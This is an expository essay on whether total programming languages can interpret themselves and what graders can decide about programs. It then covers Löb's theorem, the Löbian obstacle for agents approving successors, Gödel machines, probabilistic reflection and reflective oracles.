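Even condensed, the finished program takes up 336 kibibytes. Brown generated it with a 75-kibibyte program written in the language Idris 2. System T has only numbers and functions, so Brown had to build pairs and trees out of them. A tree, for example, becomes a numbered table of nodes, stored with the position of the root and a limit on the tree's depth. Each node lists the numbers of its children. The earlier self-reducers that Brown lists, going back to 1985, are all in languages that allow unrestricted recursion.

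For every e, the required fuel F(e) is finite, and a Python program could find it by simplifying e and counting the steps. But no System T program can compute enough fuel for every e from the code of e. If a program b could, the program that takes x and runs r(b(x), x) would be a self-evaluator without fuel, which Bauer's theorem rules out.

Bauer's proof also gives a specific program for which b provides too little fuel. To construct it, we replace the self-evaluator in the definition of g with r(b(x), x), use the successor function as f, and have *unquote* return 0 if its input is not the code of a number. The resulting g is an ordinary System T program, so it finishes on its own code c. If b provided enough fuel for the expression g(c), then g(c) would equal g(c) + 1, which is impossible. So b's estimate for g(c) is too low. Replacing b with a larger estimate produces a new g for which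 that estimate is also too low.

The Loop language has the same gap because no single Loop program can compute Meyer and Ritchie's function fₙ for every n. For each n, fₙ gives enough fuel for all programs with loops nested at most n deep, and a Loop program nested n deep can compute it. A fuel calculator for the whole language would have to handle every n. Suppose a Loop program nested m deep computed fₙ(x) from n and x. Setting n to m + 1 would turn it into a program for fₘ₊₁ nested only m deep, and Meyer and Ritchie proved that no such program exists.

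A grader written in System T can still use the fuelled self-reducer with any amount of fuel the user chooses. If the fuel runs out, the reducer returns an expression it has not finished simplifying, and the grader can recognise this and answer "unknown". A time limit on ordinary programs has a similar effect.

### Questions about all inputs

The limits on self-evaluation disappear when the grader's language is stronger than the generator's, but the all-inputs task remains undecidable no matter how strong the grader's language is.

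Take any Turing machine M, started on a blank tape, and define

$$f(n) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M \text{ halts within } n \text{ steps}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A Loop program can compute f. It stores M's state and tape as numbers, simulates one step of M on each of n passes, and returns 1 if M has halted by then. This program finishes on every input, even if M never halts. It returns 0 on every input exactly when M never halts. A grader that could decide, for every Loop program, whether it always returns 0 would therefore solve the halting problem for Turing machines, so no such grader can be written in Python or any other language.

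The same method works for the specification of `Find`. One version of the program first simulates M for as many steps as the list has entries. If M halts during the simulation, it returns the length of the list plus one, which is always wrong. Otherwise, it runs the correct `Find`. This program is total, and it is correct on every list if and only if M never halts. If M halts after a billion steps, the program is still correct on every list with fewer than a billion entries.

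In a total language, a program can confirm that any faulty program is faulty by running it on one list after another until it gives a wrong answer. No program can do this for every faulty program in a partial language, because some are faulty only because they run forever, and no program can confirm every such case. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (Matos, 2016) studies several questions whose degree of undecidability may change in this way when the functions are primitive recursive.

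Some questions about running time are also undecidable for Loop programs. A program's loops may suggest a far longer running time than it needs, for example if a deeply nested block sits inside a loop that never runs. A grader can include rules for this case and many others, but Meyer and Ritchie proved that no procedure can always tell whether a program nested three or more deep runs within a limit from the level below. Their proof also shows that no procedure can find every way to shorten a Loop program or reduce its nesting without slowing it down.

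### Which behavioural properties a grader can decide

Rice's theorem fails for primitive recursive functions, as Matos notes. "Returns 0 on input 5" is a behavioural property that some Loop programs have and others lack, and a grader can decide it by running the program on 5. In *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, Hoyrup (2015) found decidable properties that do not depend on a fixed, finite set of runs, and characterised all the decidable properties. Hoyrup's conference paper *The Decidable Properties of Subrecursive Functions* (2016) is on the same subject.

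The result applies to any total language whose programs we can number 0, 1, 2 and so on, and run with a single total evaluator. The *complexity* of a finite list of outputs is the number of the first program whose outputs on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on begin with that list. If some program produced the list, a grader can compute its complexity by running program 0, then program 1, and so on until one matches. This search always succeeds because every run finishes and at least one program matches.

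A grader can decide whether, for every n, a program's first n outputs have complexity at most 10n, even though this property concerns infinitely many outputs. For example, the complexity of program 25's outputs can never exceed 25, because program 25 itself produces them. The limit is at least 30 from n = 3 onwards, so the grader only needs to check n = 1 and n = 2.

A tester who could run this program but did not know its number could never safely accept it, because some Loop program produces all the outputs the tester has seen so far and then exceeds the allowance on the next one.

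Hoyrup proves that finite tests and growing allowances are enough to build every behavioural property whose positive cases a program can confirm. Each such property is a possibly infinite list of alternatives that a program can generate. Each alternative fixes the first few outputs and sets an allowance, such as 10n, for the complexity of the rest. A property is decidable if both it and its opposite have this form. Correctness on the specification of `Find` does not have this form, because a program that confirmed every correct version could also confirm that M never halts for every such machine M, which no program can do.

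Hoyrup also shows that a program's text adds surprisingly little to what a grader can learn by running the program. If a procedure can confirm a behavioural property by reading a program's number, a grader can confirm the same property knowing only an upper limit on that number and the program's output on any input the grader chooses. The grader lists all programs up to the limit and rules out those whose outputs differ from the tested program's. It accepts once the procedure has accepted every remaining program.

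### The cost in program length

A program in a total language can be much longer than an equivalent program in a partial language. The blog post *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) discusses a theorem about this that Manuel Blum published in 1967. The theorem applies to any total language that can express every finite table of outputs and has an evaluator in Python. For any computable growth rate f(n), such as 2ⁿ, some Python program of length n computes a total function whose shortest program in the total language is longer than f(n).

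We can prove this with the recursion theorem, which lets us write a Python program q that obtains its own source, measures its length n, and lists all programs of the total language with length at most 2ⁿ as p₁ to pₘ. On an input y between 1 and m, q runs p_y on y and returns the result plus 1. On every other input, it returns 0.

Every listed program is total, so q always finishes. Its output differs from that of p_y on input y, so no listed program computes the same function. The total language can express this function as a table of the m outputs with 0 everywhere else, but every program in that language that computes it is longer than 2ⁿ characters. If q were 1,000 characters long, the shortest such program would have more characters than there are atoms in the observable universe.

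The theorem holds for any computable rate of growth, so no computable formula limits how much longer the programs may become. But the proof uses a function chosen to be hard to write in the total language. For `Find`, by contrast, a loop with one pass per entry is about as short as a loop that stops when it finds x.

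## How types let a total language interpret itself

The proofs that a total language cannot interpret itself use whole numbers as codes, so any program that accepts numbers can take its own code as input. In a language with richer types, the code of each program can have a type that depends on the program's type. A type checker may then reject any attempt to run a program on its own code. Brown and Palsberg (2016), in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, used codes of this kind to write an interpreter for the total language System F-omega in F-omega itself. How useful such an interpreter is to a grader depends on what counts as a code and what the interpreter returns.

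### Typed lambda calculus and F-omega

The *lambda calculus* is a small programming language in which everything is a function. The expression λx. M is a function that takes an input x and returns M, and M N means M applied to N. To run a program, we repeatedly replace an application (λx. M) N with M, putting N wherever x occurs. When no such application is left, the program is in *normal form*, and that is its result. Some programs never reach a normal form, such as (λx. x x)(λx. x x), which turns into itself at every step.

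In a *typed* lambda calculus, every input has a type, and an expression counts as a program only if its types fit together. A function of type σ → τ takes an input of type σ and returns a result of type τ. In the simplest typed version, x x has no type, because x would need both type σ and type σ → τ. This excludes the looping program above. Every program in this version finishes, regardless of the order in which we carry out its steps. Such a language is *strongly normalizing*, which is the lambda calculus's version of being total.

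System F, the language of Harper's evaluator puzzle, also lets programs take types as inputs. Its identity function has the type ∀α. α → α, meaning that it takes a value of any type α and returns a value of the same type. F-omega adds functions from types to types, such as one that maps α to the type of pairs of αs. F-omega is still strongly normalizing, as Verkleij (2021) notes in *A Study In Meta*.

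### The normalization barrier

Conventional wisdom held that no strongly normalizing lambda calculus can have a self-interpreter, and textbooks and websites stated this as fact. Brown and Palsberg called this belief the *normalization barrier*. More than a year after their paper, Lynn (2017) reported in a blog post that Wikipedia still called self-interpreters impossible for System F.

The belief comes from the theorem that a total language cannot contain its own universal function, which uses the program p(x) = u(x, x) + 1. To adapt the proof to F-omega, suppose that *unquote* is a self-interpreter, write ⌜e⌝ for the code of e, and define

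$$d = \lambda x.\,\lambda y.\,(\mathrm{unquote}\;x)\;x$$

This program decodes x, applies the result to x, and wraps the answer in a function that ignores its input y. The wrapping does the job of "add 1", because no normal form equals itself with an extra λy in front. If d could take its own code as input, then

$$d\,\ulcorner d\urcorner = \lambda y.\,(\mathrm{unquote}\,\ulcorner d\urcorner)\,\ulcorner d\urcorner = \lambda y.\,(d\,\ulcorner d\urcorner)$$

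If v is the normal form of d ⌜d⌝, then λy. v is also its normal form. But a program can have only one.

Brown and Palsberg noticed that d ⌜d⌝ might not have a type, in which case it is not an F-omega program and the proof fails. In their system, the code of a program of type τ has type Exp τ, and *unquote* turns an Exp τ into a τ. If x has type Exp τ, then *unquote* x has type τ, and we can apply the result to x only if τ is a type of functions that accept an Exp τ. The obvious choice, τ = Exp τ → σ, would make τ part of itself, which F-omega does not allow.

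Some versions of d do have a type. Let I be ∀α. α → α, and let x have type Exp I. Then *unquote* x is an identity function that works on every type, including Exp I, so we can apply it to x. But this d only accepts inputs of type Exp I, and its own code ⌜d⌝ has type Exp (Exp I → σ → Exp I), where σ is the type of y. The type checker therefore rejects d ⌜d⌝, even though d and ⌜d⌝ are both well typed.

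### An interpreter that fills in a blank

The failure of one impossibility proof does not show that a self-interpreter exists, so Brown and Palsberg had to write one. They set two conditions on codes. A code must be in normal form, so that it is data and not an unfinished computation. This rules out using each program as its own code. Different programs must also have different codes, which rules out using a program's result as its code. The interpreter must then satisfy

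$$\mathrm{unquote}\,\ulcorner e\urcorner = e$$

for every well-typed program e.

*Unquote* must be an F-omega program, but the translation from e to ⌜e⌝ happens outside the language. Verkleij proves that no program in the language could perform it. Such a program would have to return different codes for 3 + 5 and 8, but both expressions have the same result, so any function in the language must give the same answer for both.

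Brown and Palsberg's simpler construction stops a program from running by putting a blank, m, in front of every function that the program applies. For example, the code of "double 3" is

$$\ulcorner \mathrm{double}\;3\urcorner = \lambda m.\,(m\;\mathrm{double})\;3$$

with any applications inside "double" marked in the same way. Until someone supplies m, the program cannot apply "double" to 3, so the code is in normal form. The interpreter supplies the identity function, which returns "double" unchanged, and the program can run again.

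Without its types, the whole interpreter is λq. q (λx. x). A code has the type

$$\mathrm{Exp}\;\tau = (\forall\alpha.\,\alpha\to\alpha)\to\tau$$

Each program's code is the program itself with blanks added, so different programs have different codes. These codes support only one operation, because each blank takes a function of type ∀α. α → α, and every function of that type behaves as the identity function.

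Their main construction has four kinds of blank, one for each way of building an F-omega program from smaller parts: defining a function, applying a function, defining a function that takes a type, and applying such a function to a type. The user of the code chooses what fills the blanks and what type of result the blanks produce. The slides for Érdi's 2015 talk *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* give some examples. To interpret the code, we fill the blanks with ordinary function definition and application. To measure the program's size, we make every blank produce a number, so the blank for an application might add the sizes of the function and its input, plus one. To check whether the program is a function definition, we make the blanks produce true or false.

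Brown and Palsberg wrote four operations besides the interpreter. One tests whether the coded program is in normal form. Another translates it into a style where each function takes an extra input representing the rest of the computation. An F-omega program can therefore analyse the text of other F-omega programs as well as run them.

### Bauer's trivial interpreter

Andrej Bauer replied that, under Brown and Palsberg's conditions, practically any total language with numbers and pairs has a self-interpreter. Bauer's example was System T, which has no self-evaluator if the codes are numbers that spell out each program's text. The trick is to code a program as a pair:

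$$\ulcorner e\urcorner = (n,\ \mathrm{nf}(e))$$

Here n is the number that encodes the text of e, and nf(e) is the normal form of e. The pair is in normal form because both halves are, and different programs have different codes because their texts have different numbers. To interpret a code, *unquote* returns its second half. This satisfies *unquote* ⌜e⌝ = e in the sense that both sides have the same normal form.

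In this construction, all the work of running e happens when someone produces the code, before the interpreter starts. Bauer admitted abusing the definition and said that Brown and Palsberg's interpreter had good structural properties that the trivial one lacked. In the post, Bauer asked readers to suggest a definition that would capture those properties.

In a comment, András Kovács pointed out that nothing inside the language shows that the two halves of a pair belong together. For example, someone could pair the number for the correct `Find` with the thousand-entry version. This pair has the same type as a genuine code, so a grader that read the first half and ran the second would be working with two different programs. With Brown and Palsberg's main construction, a grader analyses and runs the same object, filling its blanks differently for each task.

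As Lynn observed, researchers have no agreed definition of a representation or a self-interpreter. Verkleij suggests asking whether programs can define functions on codes by cases, with separate rules for variables, applications and function definitions. In the untyped lambda calculus, if codes allow this, a program can tell the three cases apart and test whether a coded term is in normal form.

In System T, even a trivial interpreter needs each program's code to have a type at least as complex as the program's own type. Bauer proved this, measuring a type's complexity by how deeply its functions take other functions as inputs. Verkleij extends the result to other total typed languages that have a suitable measure of complexity. Both constructions meet the requirement by including τ in the type of the code. An Exp τ is a function that returns a τ, and the second half of Bauer's pair has type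 τ.

### Returning a program or the code of its result

Brown and Palsberg's interpreter is a self-recogniser, because it turns a program's code back into the program, which can then run. A self-evaluator instead returns the code of the program's result. In Érdi's example, a language uses strings as codes. Given the string "3 + 5", a self-recogniser returns the expression 3 + 5, which evaluates to the number 8, while a self-evaluator returns the string "8".

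The difference between having a result and having its code matters most to a grader when the result is a function. A grader can run a function on inputs, but it needs the code to analyse the text. We cannot build a self-evaluator, which returns code, by running a self-recogniser and then coding its result, because no program in the language can do the coding.

Brown and Palsberg (2017), in *Typed Self-Evaluation via Intensional Type Functions*, presented the first lambda calculus with a self-evaluator that has a polymorphic type, meaning that one typed program handles codes of programs of every type. Their language adds two features to F-omega:

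- *Recursive types* are types defined in terms of themselves. The evaluator needs them because the code of a function contains a function from codes to codes.
- *Intensional type functions* can take a type apart, for example to extract the input type from a function type. The evaluator uses them to prove to the type checker that a function and its input have matching types.

This language is not total. The slides for Érdi's 2017 talk on the paper, also called *Typed Self-Evaluation via Intensional Type Functions*, show that recursive types are enough to define unrestricted recursion. Leaving out some conversions, let R be a type equal to R → α. If x has type R, then x can take itself as input, and x x has type α. For any function f from α to α, define

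$$g = \lambda x.\,f\,(x\;x)$$

Then g has type R → α, which is R, so we can apply g to itself:

$$g\;g = f\,(g\;g)$$

If f adds 1, then g g would have to equal itself plus one, so evaluating it never finishes. Type checking is still decidable, but a program that passes may run forever.

The 2017 result therefore leaves open whether a total language can have a useful self-evaluator. Greg Brown (not Palsberg's co-author), who wrote the fuelled self-reducer for System T, reported in 2024 that strongly normalizing languages still had no self-reducers.

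Verkleij had already found one that satisfies the formal definition, using a trick like Bauer's. Take any coding that meets the two conditions, and replace the code of each program e with a pair:

$$\ulcorner e\urcorner' = (\ulcorner e\urcorner,\ \ulcorner \mathrm{nf}(e)\urcorner)$$

The self-evaluator takes a pair and returns a pair containing the second half twice. Since the normal form of nf(e) is nf(e), the result is the new code of nf(e). We could also require the evaluator to carry out single steps of the computation, but then the code could include every step. Verkleij concludes that either the definition is faulty or the existence of a self-evaluator implies little about the language or its codes.

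### When programs arrive as text

Ding and Zhang argue that interpreters in practice receive programs as text, not as typed codes, and check the types themselves. GHCi, an interactive interpreter for Haskell, does this and prints an error message if the check fails.

Ding and Zhang therefore use a whole number as the code of every F-omega expression, whether it is well typed or not. F-omega has no built-in numbers, so they represent n as a function that applies any given function n times. Their interpreter takes a number and returns a number:

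$$\mathrm{interp}\,\ulcorner e\urcorner = \begin{cases}\ulcorner \mathrm{nf}(e)\urcorner & \text{if } e \text{ is well typed}\\ \text{error} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They also assume a function *apply*, which takes the code of e and a number x and returns the code of "e applied to x". Now define

$$p = \lambda x.\,\lambda y.\,\mathrm{interp}\,(\mathrm{apply}\;x\;x)$$

Since x is just a number, p is well typed and so is p ⌜p⌝. The type checker no longer blocks the diagonal step, because any type errors would be in the coded expression, where *interp* would catch them. It follows that

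$$p\,\ulcorner p\urcorner = \lambda y.\,\mathrm{interp}\,\ulcorner p\,\ulcorner p\urcorner\urcorner = \lambda y.\,\ulcorner \mathrm{nf}(p\,\ulcorner p\urcorner)\urcorner$$

Let N be the normal form of p ⌜p⌝. According to this equation, N is a function that ignores its input and returns N's own code. Ding and Zhang treat this as a contradiction, but it is a contradiction only if the coding prevents a program from containing its own code. Ordinary codings prevent this because each program's code is a number at least as large as the program's length. If N's code were n, N would contain n written out as n repeated applications, so N would be longer than n.

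The argument also depends on *apply*. Ding and Zhang consider it a natural assumption because applying one piece of source code to another amounts to joining two texts, but they leave open whether a cleaner definition could do without it. The assumption is safe for codes that spell out a program's text, because F-omega can do all the arithmetic that System T can, which is more than enough to code a number and join two coded texts.

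For other codings, F-omega can have *interp* but not *apply*. For example, we can pack Verkleij's pair into a single number. The first half spells out the text of e, and the second half spells out the text of its normal form, or contains an error mark if e is ill typed. Different expressions then have different codes. F-omega can easily compute *interp* by copying the second half into the first, or returning an error if it finds the mark. But, as with coding by results in System T, it cannot compute *apply*, which would have to evaluate e on x. Ding and Zhang's argument therefore rules out having both *interp* and *apply*, and it rules out *interp* alone only for codings that make *apply* easy.

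Verkleij's proof rules out self-recognisers whose codes all have the same type. It does not need *apply*, because a self-recogniser returns the program e itself, so the diagonal argument can apply e to x directly.

### What a grader can do with typed codes

Given the typed code of a `Find` program, a grader written in F-omega can use *unquote* to run the program on any list and number. Every run finishes without a fuel limit, so the grader can do the single-run task for typed codes of F-omega programs, even though it is written in the same total language.

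The usual diagonal argument fails here because a program can't obtain its own typed code. If a program that returns a number could obtain its own code, it could decode and run itself, then add 1 to the result, so its output would have to be one greater than itself. Verkleij points out that typed codes have no general counterpart to the theorem that normally gives programs access to their own code, although the theorem still holds when all codes have the same type.

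But a language model produces text, so something has to turn that text into a typed code. No F-omega program can do this for every F-omega function from numbers to numbers. If a program called *parse* could, then

$$u(x,y) = \mathrm{unquote}\,(\mathrm{parse}\;x)\;y$$

would run any such function from its number, and u(x, x) + 1 would lead to the same contradiction as before. The translation must therefore happen in a stronger language, such as Python, before the F-omega grader can start.

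A grader also can't tell from the type of a program's code whether the program is correct. The correct `Find` and the thousand-entry version have the same type, so their codes do too. *Self-Representation in Girard's System U* presented an earlier self-interpreter, for a language that is not total. A commenter discussing it on LessWrong said that the result only made it possible to type-check an AI, which was neither necessary nor sufficient for a program that improves itself.

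An F-omega grader cannot decide in general whether an F-omega program meets the specification of `Find` on every list, even with *unquote*. No grader in any language can, because F-omega, like the Loop language, can express versions of `Find` that are correct only if a given Turing machine never halts.

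## Can a system prove that its own grader is right?

No grader can recognise every correct version of `Find`, but a grader that checks proofs can safely accept any version that comes with a valid proof of correctness. We can use such a grader just by running it, but to show that it is trustworthy, we have to prove that every claim it accepts is true. We can sometimes prove this in a stronger proof system than the one the grader checks. Two theorems of mathematical logic limit what we can prove about the grader in its own system.

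### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Let S be a proof system, meaning a set of axioms and rules, that includes ordinary arithmetic. Peano arithmetic, the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers, is an example. Let C be its checker, a program that takes a text and a sentence and accepts if the text is a proof of the sentence in S. Since arithmetic can describe programs, S can express claims about C. The notation □φ stands for the sentence "C accepts some text as a proof of φ", and S ⊢ φ means "S proves φ".

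S is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) writes this as a sentence of S itself, ¬□(0 ≠ 0). Ruling out a proof of 0 ≠ 0 is enough because a system that proves any contradiction proves every sentence.

*Gödel's second theorem*, from 1931, states that if S is consistent, then S does not prove ¬□(0 ≠ 0). *Löb's theorem*, from 1955, states that for every sentence φ,

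$$\text{if } S \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } S \vdash \varphi$$

The sentence □φ → φ means "if S's checker accepts a proof of φ, then φ is true". Logicians call the collection of these sentences, one for every φ, the *reflection principle*. By Löb's theorem, S can prove □φ → φ only when it can already prove φ. A consistent system cannot prove every sentence, so it cannot prove the whole reflection principle for itself.

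Suppose φ is the contradiction 0 ≠ 0. S can refute φ, so "if C accepts a proof of φ, then φ" amounts to "C never accepts a proof of φ", which means that S is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if S proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 ≠ 0. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that Gödel's second theorem is therefore a special case of Löb's.

The same thing happens with ordinary false statements. Let φ be "the thousand-entry version of `Find` meets its specification". S can refute φ with a list of 1,001 entries in which only the last is x. But S cannot prove "if C accepts a proof of φ, then φ is true". Combined with the refutation, that would imply that C never accepts a proof of φ. A system with even one unprovable sentence is consistent, so S would have proved its own consistency.

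### Why Löb's theorem holds

The proof uses three facts about S and C:

1. If S proves a sentence, then S also proves that C accepts a proof of it, because S can follow C's run on that proof step by step.
2. S proves that if C accepts a proof of "α implies β" and a proof of α, then C accepts a proof of β. One joins the two proofs and adds a line.
3. S proves the first fact about itself, so S ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

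Now suppose that S proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma, which Tarski's theorem also uses, supplies a sentence ψ such that

$$S \vdash \psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \to \varphi)$$

Informally, ψ is "if C accepts a proof of this sentence, then φ". S can reason as follows. If C accepts a proof of ψ, then C also accepts a proof of □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. By the third fact, C also accepts a proof of □ψ, so by the second, C accepts a proof of φ. S therefore proves □ψ → □φ. With the assumption □φ → φ, S proves □ψ → φ.

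But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so S proves ψ. By the first fact, S also proves □ψ, and φ follows.

Löb's theorem also answers the logician Leon Henkin's question of whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Let h be a sentence equivalent to "C accepts a proof of this sentence". S proves h, although either verdict on h would at first seem correct. Because h is equivalent to □h, S proves □h → h, so by Löb's theorem S proves h. C accepts that proof, so h is true.

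Levine describes an application of this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. A program called FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. It can be proved in arithmetic that if there is a proof that both cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. These programs also cooperate with their copies if the limit is large enough.

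### Accepted proofs remain usable

If C accepts a text p as a proof of φ, then p is a proof of φ in S, and using it in S requires no theorem about C.

For any particular text p, S can prove "if C accepts p as a proof of φ, then φ". If C accepts p, S proves φ by following p. If C rejects p, S proves the rejection by following C's run, so the "if" part is false and the whole statement is true. But S cannot combine these infinitely many results into the single statement "if C accepts some text as a proof of φ, then φ" unless S proves φ. This is like the difference between checking `Find` on each list in turn and proving it correct on all lists.

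A mathematician who only checks finished proofs never needs the general statement that the checker is right. If S proved that statement, someone who doubted S would not learn much from the proof, since an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including that one.

A stronger system can provide better evidence that a grader is right. Standard set theory proves that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, but if set theory is consistent, it cannot prove its own reliability. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) models an improving AI system as a series of ever larger proof systems, and argues that some logical tasks remain unsolved at every stage. However, each system in the series may easily solve a task that the previous one could not.

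### The Löbian obstacle

Without the general statement, an agent has trouble when it must approve proofs that nobody has written yet. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the *Löbian obstacle*.

Let A be an agent that takes an action only after proving in S that the action is good. One possible action is to replace itself with B, a faster agent that follows the same rule and uses the same checker C. A person might argue for the replacement like this:

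1. B takes an action only if C accepts a proof that the action is good.
2. Whatever C accepts is true.
3. So every action B takes is good.

A can prove the first step by reading B's code. But the second step is the reflection principle, which A can prove only for actions it can already prove are good. So A cannot approve B with this argument, even though B is exactly as careful as A.

A could check B's actions one at a time if it could list them all in advance, but part of the reason for building B is that B will face new situations and find proofs that A hasn't found. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares about how an agent can reason reliably about its own future versions.

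A could try giving B a weaker proof system. Let S₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let S₁ be S₀ plus the reflection principle for S₀, so for each sentence, S₁ can prove that the sentence is true if S₀ proves it. Let S₂ be S₁ plus the reflection principle for S₁, and so on. An agent that uses S₃ can approve a successor that uses S₂, which can approve one that uses S₁, which can approve one that uses S₀. The agent that uses S₀ can't approve a successor this way. Starting with S₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ allows a million replacements, but each new agent can prove less than the last, and the sequence still ends.

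We could instead use the diagonal lemma to write a system that includes the reflection principle for itself. But Löb's theorem applies to this system too. Since the system proves □φ → φ for every φ, it proves every φ, including 0 ≠ 0.

Unlimited trust in successors could also lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent must make sure that someone eventually presses a button. If the agent could prove that its successor will make sure of this, it could leave the button alone. If every successor reasoned the same way, nobody would ever press the button.

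The obstacle blocks only arguments that rely on the successor's proofs being right. If B can write files to only one folder, and no file in that folder can do any harm, A can prove B harmless without trusting C. Other arguments rely on facts about the environment. Soares and Fallenstein showed that certain proof-based agents can *tile*, meaning that they approve successors similar to themselves, if they can prove some basic properties of their environment. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) then showed that causal graphs (diagrams of what affects what) with a particular structure have such properties.

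Another possibility is never to replace the checker. A reader commenting on *seeking collaborators*, a 2024 post about tiling research, preferred work on systems with a "fixed meta level", in which only the level below it becomes more powerful. People outside such a system decide whether to trust C, and the system never has to prove that C is right. But the system also can't improve the fixed part.

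### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with one program that interacts with the environment and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, the rewards, what is known about the environment, and the goal, which is to maximise a quantity called utility.

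The proof searcher tries out short programs that write proofs and propose new code. The machine runs the new code only after it has found a proof of a *target theorem*:

$$\text{utility of switching to the new code now} > \text{utility of keeping the current code}$$

A machine that keeps its current code could still find a better rewrite later, so a proof of the target theorem shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, assuming the axioms are consistent.

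The machine's target theorems can be false even if its axioms are consistent. For example, adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic gives a consistent system that proves a falsehood. The machine's axioms must also be right about the hardware and the environment. The machine cannot prove its own axioms consistent, so its designers have to judge their consistency from outside.

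Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, and that in some environments it can never prove a target theorem. Löb's theorem identifies one class of difficult cases. Suppose a rewrite is valuable only if the new proof searcher, using the same axioms, makes good rewrites later. The machine would then have to infer "this later rewrite is good" from "the new searcher will find a proof that this later rewrite is good", and the Löbian obstacle blocks that inference.

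Other rewrites are much easier to justify. Schmidhuber's example is a change that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast and takes almost no time to carry out. Both versions would find the same proofs, so the machine can compare them without showing that those proofs are right.

Recent self-improving systems use measurements instead of proof. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a 2026 conference paper by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, discusses coding agents that edit their own code. Such systems usually continue from the versions that score best on programming benchmarks, but Wang and colleagues found that an agent's score can be a poor guide to how much its later versions will improve. This kind of search avoids the Löbian obstacle because it doesn't require a proof that a new version is better, but a good score is evidence only about the tasks in the benchmark.

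### Replacing proof with belief

An agent that acts on what it believes or knows, rather than on what it can prove, can face the same problem. The proof of Löb's theorem works for any □ that satisfies the three facts, even if □ doesn't refer to proofs, as long as the language has sentences that refer to themselves. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the problem affects most standard logics of knowledge and belief.

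In the logics S4 and S5, □φ means "the agent knows φ", and □φ → φ is an axiom because nobody can know something false. Löb's theorem then makes every sentence provable. The logic KD45 leaves this axiom out because it describes belief, which can be false. But KD45 has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. This is □φ → φ for a contradictory φ, so KD45 becomes inconsistent too. The paper proposes two new logics that avoid the obstacle.

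Probabilities have a similar problem if the agent can be completely certain about its own certainty. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers the principle "if you are certain of φ, you are certain that you are certain of φ". Let λ be the sentence "you are not certain of λ", and suppose you are certain of everything you can prove. If you were certain of λ, then by the principle you would be certain that you were, and therefore certain that λ is false. You can't be certain of both λ and its negation, so you are not certain of λ. But this is what λ states, so you have proved λ and must be certain of it, which is a contradiction.

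### Probabilistic reflection

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to let a system reason about its own probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presented the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem. A language cannot contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a symbol P for the probabilities that the system assigns to its sentences. For any numbers a and b, these probabilities satisfy

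$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(a < P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b\big) = 1$$

where ⌜φ⌝ is the code of φ. If the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it does.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about the result, gives the example statement G, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If P(G) were below 0.3, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to G. If P(G) were above 0.3, the system would assign probability 1 to G being false, so P(G) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) must be exactly 0.3.

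The system can't be certain of this exact value, or it would also be certain that G is false. It is certain only that the value lies within any given positive distance of 0.3, and it assigns a 30% probability to the value being slightly below 0.3. The principle allows this because it covers only strict inequalities. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable probabilities exist for all sentences together.

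The theorem does not give a way to compute these probabilities. According to the 2013 post, nobody had yet shown how a self-modifying agent could use the system to get around the Löbian obstacle.

A later post, *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, proves a further limit. Probabilities are *coherent* if they obey the ordinary laws of probability. If a system's probabilities are coherent and satisfy Christiano and colleagues' principle, the system must give probability 0 to the statement that they are coherent and satisfy a version of the principle for every sentence. People working on the problem had hoped that the system could give this statement a small probability and become more confident over time, but conditioning on evidence in the usual way can't raise a probability of 0. As with the proof checker, the system can have a useful property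 in every case without being able to give any positive probability to the claim that it has the property in general.

### Oracles that answer at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) studies programs that can flip coins and query an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. Given a program M and a number p, a *reflective oracle* O answers whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. M may itself query O, and it returns either 0 or 1 with probability 1. O must answer 1 if M's probability of returning 1 is greater than p, and 0 if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, O may answer at random.

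Consider a program that asks whether it will probably return 1, then does the opposite:

$$M = 1 - O(M, 0.5)$$

Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were greater than 0.5, the oracle would always have to answer 1, making 1 − q equal to 0. If 1 − q were less than 0.5, the oracle would always have to answer 0, making 1 − q equal to 1. The only consistent value of q is therefore 0.5. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can satisfy its conditions for all such programs.

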